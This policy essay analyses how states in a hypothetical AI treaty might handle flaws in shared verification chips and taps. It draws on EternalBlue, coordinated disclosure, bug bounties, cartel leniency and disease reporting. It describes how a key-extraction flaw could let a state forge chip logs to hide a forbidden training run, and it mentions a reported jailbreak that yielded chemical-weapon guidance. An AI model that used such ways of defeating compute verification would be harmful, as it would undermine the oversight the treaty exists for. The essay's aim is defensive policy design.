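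In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release stolen NSA tools. The Washington Post reported that the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned that one of its tools, EternalBlue, had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that used the same flaw to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them.

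WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed it on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. By then it had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the National Audit Office. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million, and one risk-modelling firm estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used EternalBlue, along with other methods, in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House put its cost at about $10 billion.

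Defenders of the NSA's decision reply that Microsoft's repair had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. According to the security company Kaspersky, nearly all the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. On this view, slow patching and a theft caused the damage, and an earlier report to Microsoft would have left many of the same careless users exposed. Defenders can also point to the intelligence that EternalBlue produced, but it remains secret, so outsiders cannot assess its value.

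Many organisations would have replaced their computers within five years, and the new machines would have come with the flaw already repaired, so the point about patching is only partly right. Anyone who keeps a secret risks having it stolen, and using a flaw can also reveal it. Symantec, another security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared, perhaps after copying them from an attack it had observed.

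It is also unclear whether the equities process ever considered EternalBlue. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013, and that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council. If the Post's account is right, the NSA had the flaw during part of that period, so the agency using it was probably also the only one deciding whether to keep it.

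### When AI finds the flaws

Nine years later the supply of flaws is far larger. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that AI is finding so many flaws that the American process for keeping them for offensive operations must change. They recall that the NSA held some flaws so dangerous that its own hackers wanted to tell the software's maker. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, note that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. A board that meets monthly and gives agencies five days to comment on each case could manage the American government's 39 disclosures in 2023. If the agencies' own AI tools began to find thousands, officials could not discuss each one, and they would in practice apply the default to most.

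AI-enabled discovery also makes a flaw less valuable to keep secret, because a rival with similar tools may soon find it too. In an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, points to such discovery in both the United States and China. She wants disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort. The security company Rapid7 has also called for updates to the equities process.

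The US government has so far concentrated on repairing flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme to speed up the discovery, ranking and patching of AI-found flaws (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

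A treaty's list of shared tools would be short, so an equities board could still examine each flaw in them by hand. But both states would use their best AI systems to search the same few chips and taps. This makes it more likely that both would find the same flaw and that each board would be deciding whether to keep it secret.

### Applying the charter to the attested chips

The table shows, by analogy, how A's officials might answer the American charter's main questions about the key-extraction flaw.

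| Question for the board | Answer for the key-extraction flaw | Does the question suit a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| How many people use the product, and how far do they rely on it? | The two states have declared 20,000 chips, and both rely on the logs | Partly: 20,000 looks tiny beside the number of Windows computers, but the whole agreement may rest on them |
| Will others find the flaw, and would anyone notice them using it? | Others may well find it, and forged logs look innocent | Yes |
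| Can the maker repair it? | Perhaps only with new hardware | Yes |
| What is it worth for operations? | It could hide 2.88 million chip-hours a month | No: it counts the power to cheat as a benefit |
| Would disclosure reveal sources or methods? | It would reveal some of A's skill at breaking chips | Yes |
| What would exposure do to foreign relations? | B might leave the agreement | Partly: it treats the agreement as one interest among many |

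The defensive questions carry over best, and the question of how widespread a flaw is becomes easier to answer. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge a flaw's risk because they cannot tell how many other products contain their code. Under the agreement, A and B have declared their chips and know how many there are. The question about sources and methods also carries over, and it gives A a legitimate reason to hesitate before disclosing a flaw.

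The operational questions fit shared verification technology badly because an equities process serves one government's interests. The American board counts harm to American agencies, businesses and the public. Harm to a foreign government that relies on the product is not in itself a reason to disclose the flaw, and is often the reason for keeping it secret. But if A's board gave no weight to B's reliance on the logs, it would be ignoring what A agreed to.

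The charter allows officials to keep a flaw only for lawful purposes, which rules out the worst use, hiding a training run that a treaty forbids. A board that took this seriously could justify keeping a flaw only for its value as intelligence on B. The key-extraction method offers a little intelligence, since A can search B's logs for signs of the same forgery, and the leak in the network taps offers much more. The case for discretion is therefore weakest for a false-pass flaw, which mainly helps its holder cheat, and stronger for a leak flaw that would expose cheating. Even with a leak flaw, B would be right to object that it had not agreed to the spying.

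A disclosure rate that sounds generous for ordinary software would also be too low for a treaty. Suppose A and B each find ten flaws a year in the shared tools and each board keeps one secret, which matches the American claim of 90 per cent disclosure. After three years each state holds three flaws, probably the most powerful it found. A single method of forging logs would be enough to hide a forbidden training run. Before keeping a flaw, A's officials would need to ask whether A would have signed the agreement if it had known that B's board could keep the same flaw, and the charter does not include that question.

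When the NSA lost control of EternalBlue, it could still warn Microsoft, which released a patch in time to protect anyone who installed it. But if thieves took the key-extraction method from A's laboratory, a warning to the manufacturer might come years too late to replace the chips. A government that expects to fall back on a late warning should therefore report a hardware flaw sooner than a software flaw. The charter's option of "indirect means" might let A report the flaw without admitting that it had found it, if both states trusted an intermediary to pass on the message.

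## The case for confidential disclosure through a coordinator

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has been an intermediary of this kind for computer security since 1988. It receives reports of flaws, arranges repairs among the companies whose products share them, and then publishes advisories. A treaty could adopt a similar arrangement, in which A reports the flaw to a coordinator in confidence.

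Confidential disclosure through a coordinator could work with or without a binding duty to report. If A reports a flaw directly to B, B gets a working method of forgery and learns how good A's laboratories are. A coordinator can delay B's access to the method and partly hide A's technical ability, so a state that would otherwise have kept quiet may decide to report.

### How security researchers handle a flaw

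Coordinated vulnerability disclosure involves a finder, a vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the product) and sometimes a coordinator. It usually runs like this:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the vendor does not answer, or several vendors share the flaw, the finder turns to a coordinator.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
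3. The participants agree on an embargo, during which only those working on the repair know the details.
4. The vendor writes and tests the repair. Companies that build the product into their own may get early notice so that they can prepare.
5. The vendor releases the repair with a public advisory, and the finder can then publish its own account.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they investigate and repair flaws in between. CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure also covers deployers, who have to install the repair. It has plenty of advice on vendors who ignore reports, but deployers who want a flaw to remain unrepaired are a problem specific to treaties.

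Vendors do ignore reports. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), most AI companies have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round an AI model's safeguards. Those that do usually impose non-disclosure agreements that can silence the researcher indefinitely, and they grade the severity themselves. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, since acknowledging a report creates a record that plaintiffs could use.

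A chip maker in B would have the same reason to keep A's report secret, and its government might encourage it to. If a coordinator can publish after a set time, the maker no longer decides whether the flaw is disclosed.

### Who would play each part in a treaty

Under a verification agreement, the finder is a government, and its treaty ministry would normally report on behalf of whichever agency or laboratory found the flaw. The vendor is the chip's maker, which may be in A, B or neither. The users include both states' inspectors, who rely on the chips' logs, and both states' data centres, which run the chips. A warning to users therefore also reaches people who could exploit the flaw.

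A treaty secretariat with its own staff, like the IAEA's, could act as coordinator. It would already be scheduling inspections, so it could order extra checks without giving the reason. But its staff would come from member states, and some staff might pass what they learn to their governments. The technical body in the MIRI draft would be a poor coordinator because it must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing.

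A and B would each appoint half the engineers on a joint technical body. This might be easier to negotiate, since neither state has to trust an outsider, and the engineers could repeat an attack in front of one another. However, both governments would learn every detail on the first day. A joint body is therefore much better suited to a software error that the parties can fix in a week than to a defect in silicon.

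A neutral laboratory in a third country could confirm a flaw without telling either government how the flaw works. It would need staff with the rare ability to break into advanced chips, and intelligence services, including the host country's, would want to infiltrate it.

The treaty could reduce these risks by dividing the work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already sends inspection samples to at least two laboratories it has approved. Under a verification treaty, a secretariat could likewise receive reports and order extra checks, two laboratories in different countries could confirm each flaw, and a joint body could approve the repair. The table shows who would learn what under that arrangement.

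| Step | False-pass flaw | False-alarm flaw | Leak flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The secretariat gets the full report. Inspectors hear only that they should add other checks | The secretariat gets the full report. Both governments hear that it has suspended accusations resting on this tool alone | The secretariat gets the full report. Both governments hear at once that they should stop putting secrets into the tool |
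| Confirmation | The two laboratories get the method | The laboratories get the method and any disputed evidence | The laboratories get the method and test it on dummy secrets |
| Embargo | The maker gets the method | The maker gets the method. An accused state gets the laboratories' verdict on the evidence against it | The maker gets the method. Each state learns which of its secrets the tool had exposed |
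| Repair | The joint body gets the repair and a way to test it | The same | The same |
| Publication | Everyone learns which past accounts are in doubt | Everyone learns which past accusations need another look | Everyone learns what kind of secret was at risk, but not whose |

The first notice differs most between the columns because each kind of flaw does a different harm. If B copies A's model, A cannot undo the loss, so the warning about a leak has to go out before anyone has confirmed it. A mistaken warning only pauses testing. An early warning about a false-pass flaw may prompt the other side to look for it, so the secretariat has more reason to say little. A flaw that causes false alarms is urgent mainly when an accusation is already pending.

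### The key-extraction flaw, from first notice to publication

If the maker of the attested chips is in B, the key-extraction flaw falls under all three types, so the secretariat has to take the precautions for each.

On the first day, A's ministry sends the secretariat the method, its effect and the date of discovery. The secretariat tells A and B to stop loading models into trusted execution environments on these chips, and it suspends any accusation that rests only on a signed log. It also asks both states for digital fingerprints of all their past monthly accounts. The fingerprints prevent anyone who later learns the method from rewriting old accounts unnoticed, though they do not prove that the accounts were honest.

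The two laboratories then repeat the attack on chips they pick at random from both states' stocks, since A could have tampered with a chip it supplied. A's report is right if a laboratory can use an extracted key and an ordinary computer to sign a log of work that no chip did, and the verifier's software accepts the log.

The secretariat then gives the maker the method and has to assume that B's government now has it too. Until the flaw is repaired, both states can forge logs, so inspectors need other evidence, which they could get by rerunning a random sample of the declared work. A hidden training run at the MIRI draft's limit would take up about 3.9 per cent of a monthly account. If all the log entries are the same size, an entry picked at random has a 0.961 chance of being genuine, and a sample of *n* entries misses the run with a probability of about 0.961ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent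 at 76 entries. If A diverted 4,000 of its 10,000 chips, six entries would be enough. These figures hold only if a rerun always exposes a false entry, which nobody can yet guarantee, and the state has kept the data needed to repeat the work.

If the key leaks through software, an update might fix the flaw. Otherwise the maker has to design a new chip, and A and B have to replace 20,000 chips. The attack needs physical access, so inspectors could meanwhile seal the server racks and watch them with cameras. How long the details should stay secret during the wait is a separate dispute.

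After the repair, the secretariat publishes the flaw's effect, the relevant dates and a list of the doubtful accounts. It might withhold the laboratory method if banks or cloud companies still use the old chips. It could also leave out A's name, although B would guess it because the agreement has only two parties. Guessing would be harder if the secretariat also accepted reports from universities and independent researchers.

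### Coordinators at work in 2026

The American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, shows how a government coordinator can struggle even when the parties are friendly. Reports come in through VINCE, a platform run by CERT/CC, and software ranks them before CERT/CC's staff decide which to pursue. The White House (2026) said in its July launch announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

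Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers. Her company, Luta Security, argues in *Gold Eagle* that the US government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling flaws. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, named getting companies to take part as one of the biggest challenges. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) gives one reason companies might not take part, reporting a lawyer's warning that a bank that sends in a flaw could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

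A treaty secretariat would handle far fewer reports, but they would be a more tempting target, since almost every one would describe a way to cheat on the agreement or steal a rival's model.

A foreign government would have another reason to object to Gold Eagle. President Trump's executive order gave the director of the NSA, which collects flaws for spying, a part in forming the clearinghouse (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). The order does not show that the NSA sees every report, but Beijing would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

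China's official databases raise the same suspicion. Recorded Future, an American security company, examined 300 flaws in CNNVD, a database with links to China's Ministry of State Security. It concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing several serious ones. In one case the Chinese entry appeared 57 days after the American one, and a Chinese hacking group was exploiting the flaw during that gap. Recorded Future chose flaws with unusual delays or links to Chinese hackers, so its sample cannot show how common such delays were. Even so, neither country's clearinghouse could serve as the coordinator for a treaty between them.

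OpenAI's plan for AI-found flaws leaves more control with the software's maintainers. It grew out of a two-month effort to repair PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif found a critical PHP flaw with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws involved.

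Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the plan's five stages. First, maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a repair and use frontier AI models to look for ways around it. Second, they give a head start to organisations that need one, such as hosting companies. Governments join at the third stage, and more distributors and operators join at the fourth. At the fifth, after the patch is released, the responders publish guidance and help people install it. Access depends on an organisation's protective role, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret. Each participant gets only what its job requires, which can range from traces of an attack to a working exploit.

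That last rule would carry over well to a treaty, since an inspector who reruns log entries doesn't need to know how to extract a key. The order of the stages would not carry over well, because the governments in a treaty are the users. OpenAI also leaves the final decision on access to the maintainers, which in the example would be a company in B.

All the participants in the PHP embargo wanted it to succeed, but they found the effort harder to finish than to run. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls it a model of cooperation in some ways, but one that broke down "at the moment of truth". On 21 October companies around the world scrambled to install the patches, and many sites had already gone offline as a precaution.

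### When early notice arms the recipient

Microsoft has learned how much can go wrong when a recipient of confidential details may not share the sender's aims. Its Active Protections Program gives about 100 security companies early details of flaws, usually two weeks before the patch, so they can update their own products. Members sign non-disclosure agreements. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted at least 19 Chinese companies among them.

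In May 2025 a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July. By its own analysis, hackers had been exploiting SharePoint since at least the day before, and they were able to bypass the patch, as ProPublica reported. Microsoft released the final repairs on 21 July, after mass exploitation had begun. The attackers took over more than 400 servers, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Microsoft attributed the attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China.

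Those facts are well established, but the leak is only a suspicion. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reported that the first attacks came hours after some members of the programme had received details. On 25 July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) cited unnamed people who said Microsoft was investigating whether the programme was the source. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said outright, "A leak happened here somewhere". The timing is consistent with a leak, but the hackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned something from the contest. Microsoft has not publicly named a leaker.

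eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* reported that in 2012 Microsoft identified Hangzhou DPTech Technologies as the member of the group that had leaked attack code for a Windows flaw, and expelled it. In 2021 Microsoft investigated at least two Chinese members after hackers exploited another flaw that it had shared about two weeks before the patch, according to TechCentral. The suspected leak was not confirmed.

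Microsoft tightened the programme in July 2025 without waiting for proof. *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (Bloomberg, 2025) quotes a Microsoft spokesman saying that the limits apply to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which include China. Those members no longer get sample attack code. They get a general written description when the patch comes out (Windows Central, *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*).

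A treaty coordinator could not copy this rule. Microsoft can manage without its Chinese partners, but a two-party treaty cannot work without B. If the secretariat routinely gave A's engineers details that it withheld from B's, B would have no reason to trust the repaired chips.

### When a public notice reads as an accusation

If A lacks a confidential channel it trusts, it can publish what it has found. A dispute in 2026 suggests how a rival might take that. The China National Vulnerability Database issued a notice about what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites the episode, along with American restrictions on Chinese robots and power inverters, as a sign that distrust has spread into AI security. Xiao does not describe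 the flaw, but "backdoor" implies that somebody put it there on purpose. Readers in Washington could take the notice as a security warning or as retaliation in a trade dispute, and the word does not help them tell which it was.

Claude is not a verification tool, but a public notice about the attested chips would meet the same reaction, and the agreement would be at stake. A coordinator can separate the claim that signed logs may be false from the claim that someone planted the flaw. Its first notice would make only the first claim. After two laboratories that work for neither state had confirmed the flaw, a separate inquiry would consider whether someone planted it.

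Xiao's own, more modest proposal is for the two governments to name emergency contact points for AI, which could later handle notices about vulnerabilities. A could then tell B about a flaw before going public, though B would still have only A's word that the flaw exists. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reassures volunteers that "A report is not a breach." Two rival states would need to state in their agreement that reporting a flaw is not a breach.

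### Limiting what a notice gives away

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. In a treaty, the secretariat would send the same details to A, B and the maker in the same hour. B's government would then get no head start through the maker, and neither state could complain of hearing last. But simultaneous notice does not make the states equally safe, because if only B wants to cheat, only B gains from the details. So the extra inspections and reruns have to begin before the details go out.

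A second safeguard is a sealed deposit. A writes its report *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and computes a fingerprint of the two, *c* = H(*m*, *r*), where H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. A gives the secretariat only *c*. When A later reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the report existed on the day of the deposit. A cannot substitute a different report, because it would need to find one with the same fingerprint. The random number stops B from testing guesses about the report's contents. If B finds the flaw a year later and accuses A of inventing its story, A can reveal *m* and *r*.

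If A had to deposit only the fingerprint, it could do so for every flaw it found, keep the flaws secret, and open a deposit in its defence only when someone caught it. The treaty would therefore have to set a date for opening each deposit and provide a way to open it if A refuses. A could deposit the encrypted report itself and split the key into three shares, held by A, B and the secretariat, any two of which would recover the key. Hackers who broke into the secretariat could not read the reports, which largely answers Moussouris's objection. B and the secretariat could open a report on the due date without A. They could also open it early if B had bribed or infiltrated the secretariat, so A might insist that a neutral laboratory hold the secretariat's share instead.

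The secretariat could also reveal that a flaw exists before giving details. Website owners who went offline before the PHP patches came out protected themselves without knowing how the attack worked. But OpenAI warns, "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". If the secretariat told B that the chips' key storage was weak, B's laboratory would know where to look, and AI tools would speed up the search. The first notice should therefore describe the flaw's effect without naming the affected component.

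Even a request for extra inspections is a clue if the secretariat makes one only when it has received a report. It could hide the real alerts by also ordering extra checks at random when it has no report, though this would burden both states. That would work for a flaw in a power meter or a method of disguising a training run, but not for the key-extraction flaw, because the secretariat has to tell both states outright to stop loading their models. None of these precautions can keep the method from the maker once its engineers start work on the repair. If the maker is in B, A has to decide whether it can accept that before it sends the report.

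## The case for rewards and amnesty

A state that finds a flaw will find it easier to report if it benefits from doing so and isn't punished. Supporters of rewards and of amnesty, a promise not to punish a party for what its own report reveals, think these incentives matter more than the wording of a duty. In their view, people and governments keep quiet when reporting would hurt them more than silence, whatever agreements they have signed, and report when doing so is safe and benefits them. But a scientist may fear prison, a company may fear lawsuits, and a government may fear weakening itself against a rival, so an incentive that works on one may not work on the others.

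### Bounties for scientists

Bug bounties compete with a private market. Apple has doubled its top award to $2 million for a chain of flaws as powerful as those used in commercial spyware, and bonuses can take the total above $5 million. Exploit brokers bid for the same discoveries and sell them to clients who want to use them, without telling the maker. One broker, Crowdfense, offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that needs no action by the owner and leaves no trace, according to ForkLog. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* says Crowdfense is based in the United Arab Emirates and sells to a group of institutional clients. In 2023 SecurityWeek reported that a Russian broker, Operation Zero, was advertising $20 million.

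Chip makers offer far smaller maximum rewards than Apple. 3DTested's *Apple doubles security bounty to $2 million*, an article on a hardware site, lists maximum awards of $100,000 at Intel and $30,000 at AMD.

| Buyer | What it buys | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Flaws in its own products | $30,000 |
| Intel | Flaws in its own products | $100,000 |
| Apple | Flaws in its own products | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |
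| Crowdfense | Ways into Android phones | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | Ways into iPhones | $7 million |
| Operation Zero (2023) | Ways into mobile phones | $20 million |

These are maximum prices, and few sellers get them. Google paid about $17 million in bounties in all of 2025, by ForkLog's count. No broker in the table advertises a price for forging an AI chip's logs, but a government that wanted to cheat could justify paying a lot for it. Without the key-extraction method, A would have to smuggle in 4,000 undeclared chips to get the same hidden capacity, which would cost $100 million at an assumed $25,000 each.

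A bounty does not have to match that sum, because a scientist who takes it breaks no law, can later publish under her own name, and need not worry about what a buyer will do with the flaw. The parties could also afford to match what brokers pay. At the same assumed price per chip, the 20,000 declared chips cost $500 million, so a $20 million award would add 4 per cent to the bill.

Researchers also worry that a company will take their method and then dispute that it works. Apple has introduced flags that let a researcher demonstrate a flaw objectively and collect the award sooner. A treaty's secretariat could do something similar by inviting anyone to sign a message with the secret key of a particular test chip. Anyone who succeeded would prove the flaw before describing it, and the secretariat would pay once it received the method.

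Bounties can also tempt people to create the flaws they are paid to find. An engineer who helped design the chip could leave a weakness in it and let a friend claim the award. The rules should therefore exclude anyone who worked on the component, although this would not stop a careful accomplice. A bounty gives little incentive to staff in A's secret laboratory, whose discoveries belong to their government and who may go to prison for selling them.

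### Protection for people inside

Those employees need protection more than money. *Article X* of the annotated treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, like the MIRI draft, protects whistleblowers and obliges states to offer them asylum. It lists "evasion of verification" among the things they may report. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates at risk. States must prevent dismissal, prosecution, violence and other retaliation, and mistreating a whistleblower is itself a breach of the treaty. Non-disclosure agreements cannot stop a protected report. The treaty's agency must offer a confidential channel, and states must provide safe travel documents.

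A's engineer could use this article if her laboratory had forged logs or planned to. Without a duty to report, she probably could not use it if the laboratory had only hoarded the method. The text also promises "incentives" without saying what they are, so she might give up her career and country and get only safety in return. American securities law pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money the government collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. A breach of an AI treaty might produce no fine to share, so the parties would have to set up a fund for rewards.

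Governments would find the ban on prosecution hard to accept because it would cover staff who had revealed classified work. They would also object to letting the person choose who receives the report. Article X protects a person who goes either to the agency or to any party, so A's engineer could take the key-extraction method straight to B and claim protection. B's intelligence service could then recruit spies in A's laboratories and call them whistleblowers. For reports that contain a working method, the treaty should protect only those who go to the secretariat.

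### The race to confess

Competition authorities run leniency programmes for cartels, which are groups of rival companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. The first member to confess and cooperate escapes punishment, while the others face fines and, in some countries, prison, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The United States introduced such a programme in 1978 and strengthened it in 1993.

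The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that escape detection. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model of how cartels form and collapse and tested it on every American cartel indictment and information report (a charge brought without a grand jury) over 20 years. If leniency helps the authorities catch cartels, discoveries should jump just after the 1993 reform, as members of existing cartels confess. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later drop below their old level because there are fewer left to find. Miller found both changes. His estimates imply that cartels formed about 60 per cent less often and that the detection rate rose by about 60 per cent. These figures depend on the model, and something else could have changed the number of cartels in the 1990s.

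Later work is more mixed. Brenner (2009) studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. After the EU introduced leniency in 1996, investigations were about a year and a half shorter, but Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels caught. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 per cent of leniency applications to the US Justice Department arrived after it had opened an investigation, which suggests that leniency does more to help authorities complete cases than to help them open new ones.

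OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) also reports a 58 per cent drop in leniency applications between 2015 and 2021. This might mean that there are fewer cartels or that companies no longer think confessing is worth the trouble. Applications to the European Commission, however, rose for a third year in a row in 2023, according to Allen & Overy's *Immunity and leniency pipeline continues general decline*.

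Several companies might know about a flaw in the attested chips, including the maker, a subcontractor that tested the key storage and a cloud provider that noticed odd logs. A treaty could oblige each state to fine companies that conceal such flaws and to exempt the first one that tells the secretariat. Laboratory experiments in which students act as firms suggest two conditions for this to work. Kim and Noussair found that players were more likely to confess when fines were higher. Bodnar and colleagues found that letting victims sue for damages made cartels more stable unless the law shielded the company that confessed. A chip maker that could avoid a government fine by confessing, but would then face lawsuits from its customers, would probably stay silent.

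The race to report disappears when only one company knows. A laboratory with a secret method and no accomplices has to fear only that somebody else will rediscover it. Amnesty also cannot replace a duty to report, because it helps only as much as the punishment it lifts would hurt. If keeping a flaw secret were lawful, A and its companies would need no amnesty.

### Forgiving honest mistakes

Leniency forgives deliberate wrongdoing to expose it. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out a scheme for people who break a rule by accident. The FAA regulates American flying and punishes violations, but since 1975 pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names, returns the identifying strip to the sender as a receipt, and keeps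 no copy.

If the FAA learns of the violation by another route, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

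The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence unless it concerns a crime or accident, in which case NASA passes it on with the names attached. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the scheme's confidentiality.

This would suit the technicians who run verification equipment. Suppose an engineer in one of B's data centres connects a network tap wrongly, so that it misses traffic from 200 chips for a week. She has accidentally created a false-pass flaw. If she expects punishment, she may quietly reconnect the cable, and nobody will learn that a week of records is incomplete. With a ten-day waiver, she can report it safely. Anonymity would be weaker than in aviation, however, because only a few people could have made that mistake.

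### What happened to South Africa

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021 (Arise News, *South Africa punished for detecting new Omicron variant*). Within days the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others had imposed travel bans on South Africa and its neighbours, SABC News reported. The foreign ministry, DIRCO, called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in a statement on 27 November, *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). It pointed out that other countries had detected new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa and had been treated very differently.

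According to a commentary published by the South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC), two days after South Africa announced the Omicron variant, scientists in Belgium identified it in a traveller who had come from Egypt through Turkey and had no ties to southern Africa. The travel bans therefore fell on the country that had looked for the variant and reported it, while the virus was probably already elsewhere. The governments that imposed the bans may have meant only to protect their own people. State A could suffer in the same way after reporting a chip flaw if state B, with no wish to punish anyone, stopped accepting A's logs.

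South Africa did report, so the episode does not show that penalties stop governments from reporting. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) provides better evidence, from meningitis reports by 54 African countries. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required visitors to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. Governments may have feared that a report would cause problems for their pilgrims. Compared with the earlier trend, an extra 5 per cent of the countries stopped reporting cases each year. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an outbreak had passed a set threshold. From then on, an extra 6.2 per cent began reporting each year.

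The researchers used measles, which neither policy affected, as a comparison. The rise in reporting after 1996 held up well, but the earlier fall shrank to 3.4 per cent a year and became statistically weak. WHO also standardised its reporting methods at about the time the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the increase. The researchers warn that such data cannot prove cause, but the pattern across countries fits their explanation. Reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. A country in the belt would not have been believed if it claimed to have no cases, whereas the others could keep quiet without arousing suspicion. A chip flaw produces no patients, so a state that finds one is even freer to hide it.

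Two other studies support this. *Concealing Disease*, by Catherine Worsnop, examined how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found that unwillingness, as well as inability, caused delays. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists still described political and bureaucratic obstacles alongside shortages of staff and laboratories.

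States amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. A review committee had advised them to change the incentives so that prompt reporting no longer brought travel bans. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, write that the amendments left the rules on travel restrictions unclear. (Gostin sat on the committee.) The only change to the article on these restrictions lets WHO's director-general help the affected state and the state imposing the ban consult each other. A country in South Africa's position could ask for talks but could not force the ban to be lifted.

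The 2024 amendments did more to reward reporting. They oblige WHO to help countries get vaccines and treatments in an emergency and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding, though the commitments are heavily qualified. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments, but seven of them did so only until their parliaments could approve the changes.

### What a state could be offered

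A cash reward large enough to change a scientist's life would make no difference to a government. Permission to train larger models would interest the state that found the flaw, but such training is what the agreement limits. The meningitis scheme suggests a better model, in which the reward helps to solve the reported problem. Both states could pay into a fund that replaces defective chips and lends inspectors equipment in the meantime, so that A's report would not leave it with a bill or a closed data centre. The analogy is imperfect because a country with meningitis wants the outbreak to end, while A may want to keep the flaw.

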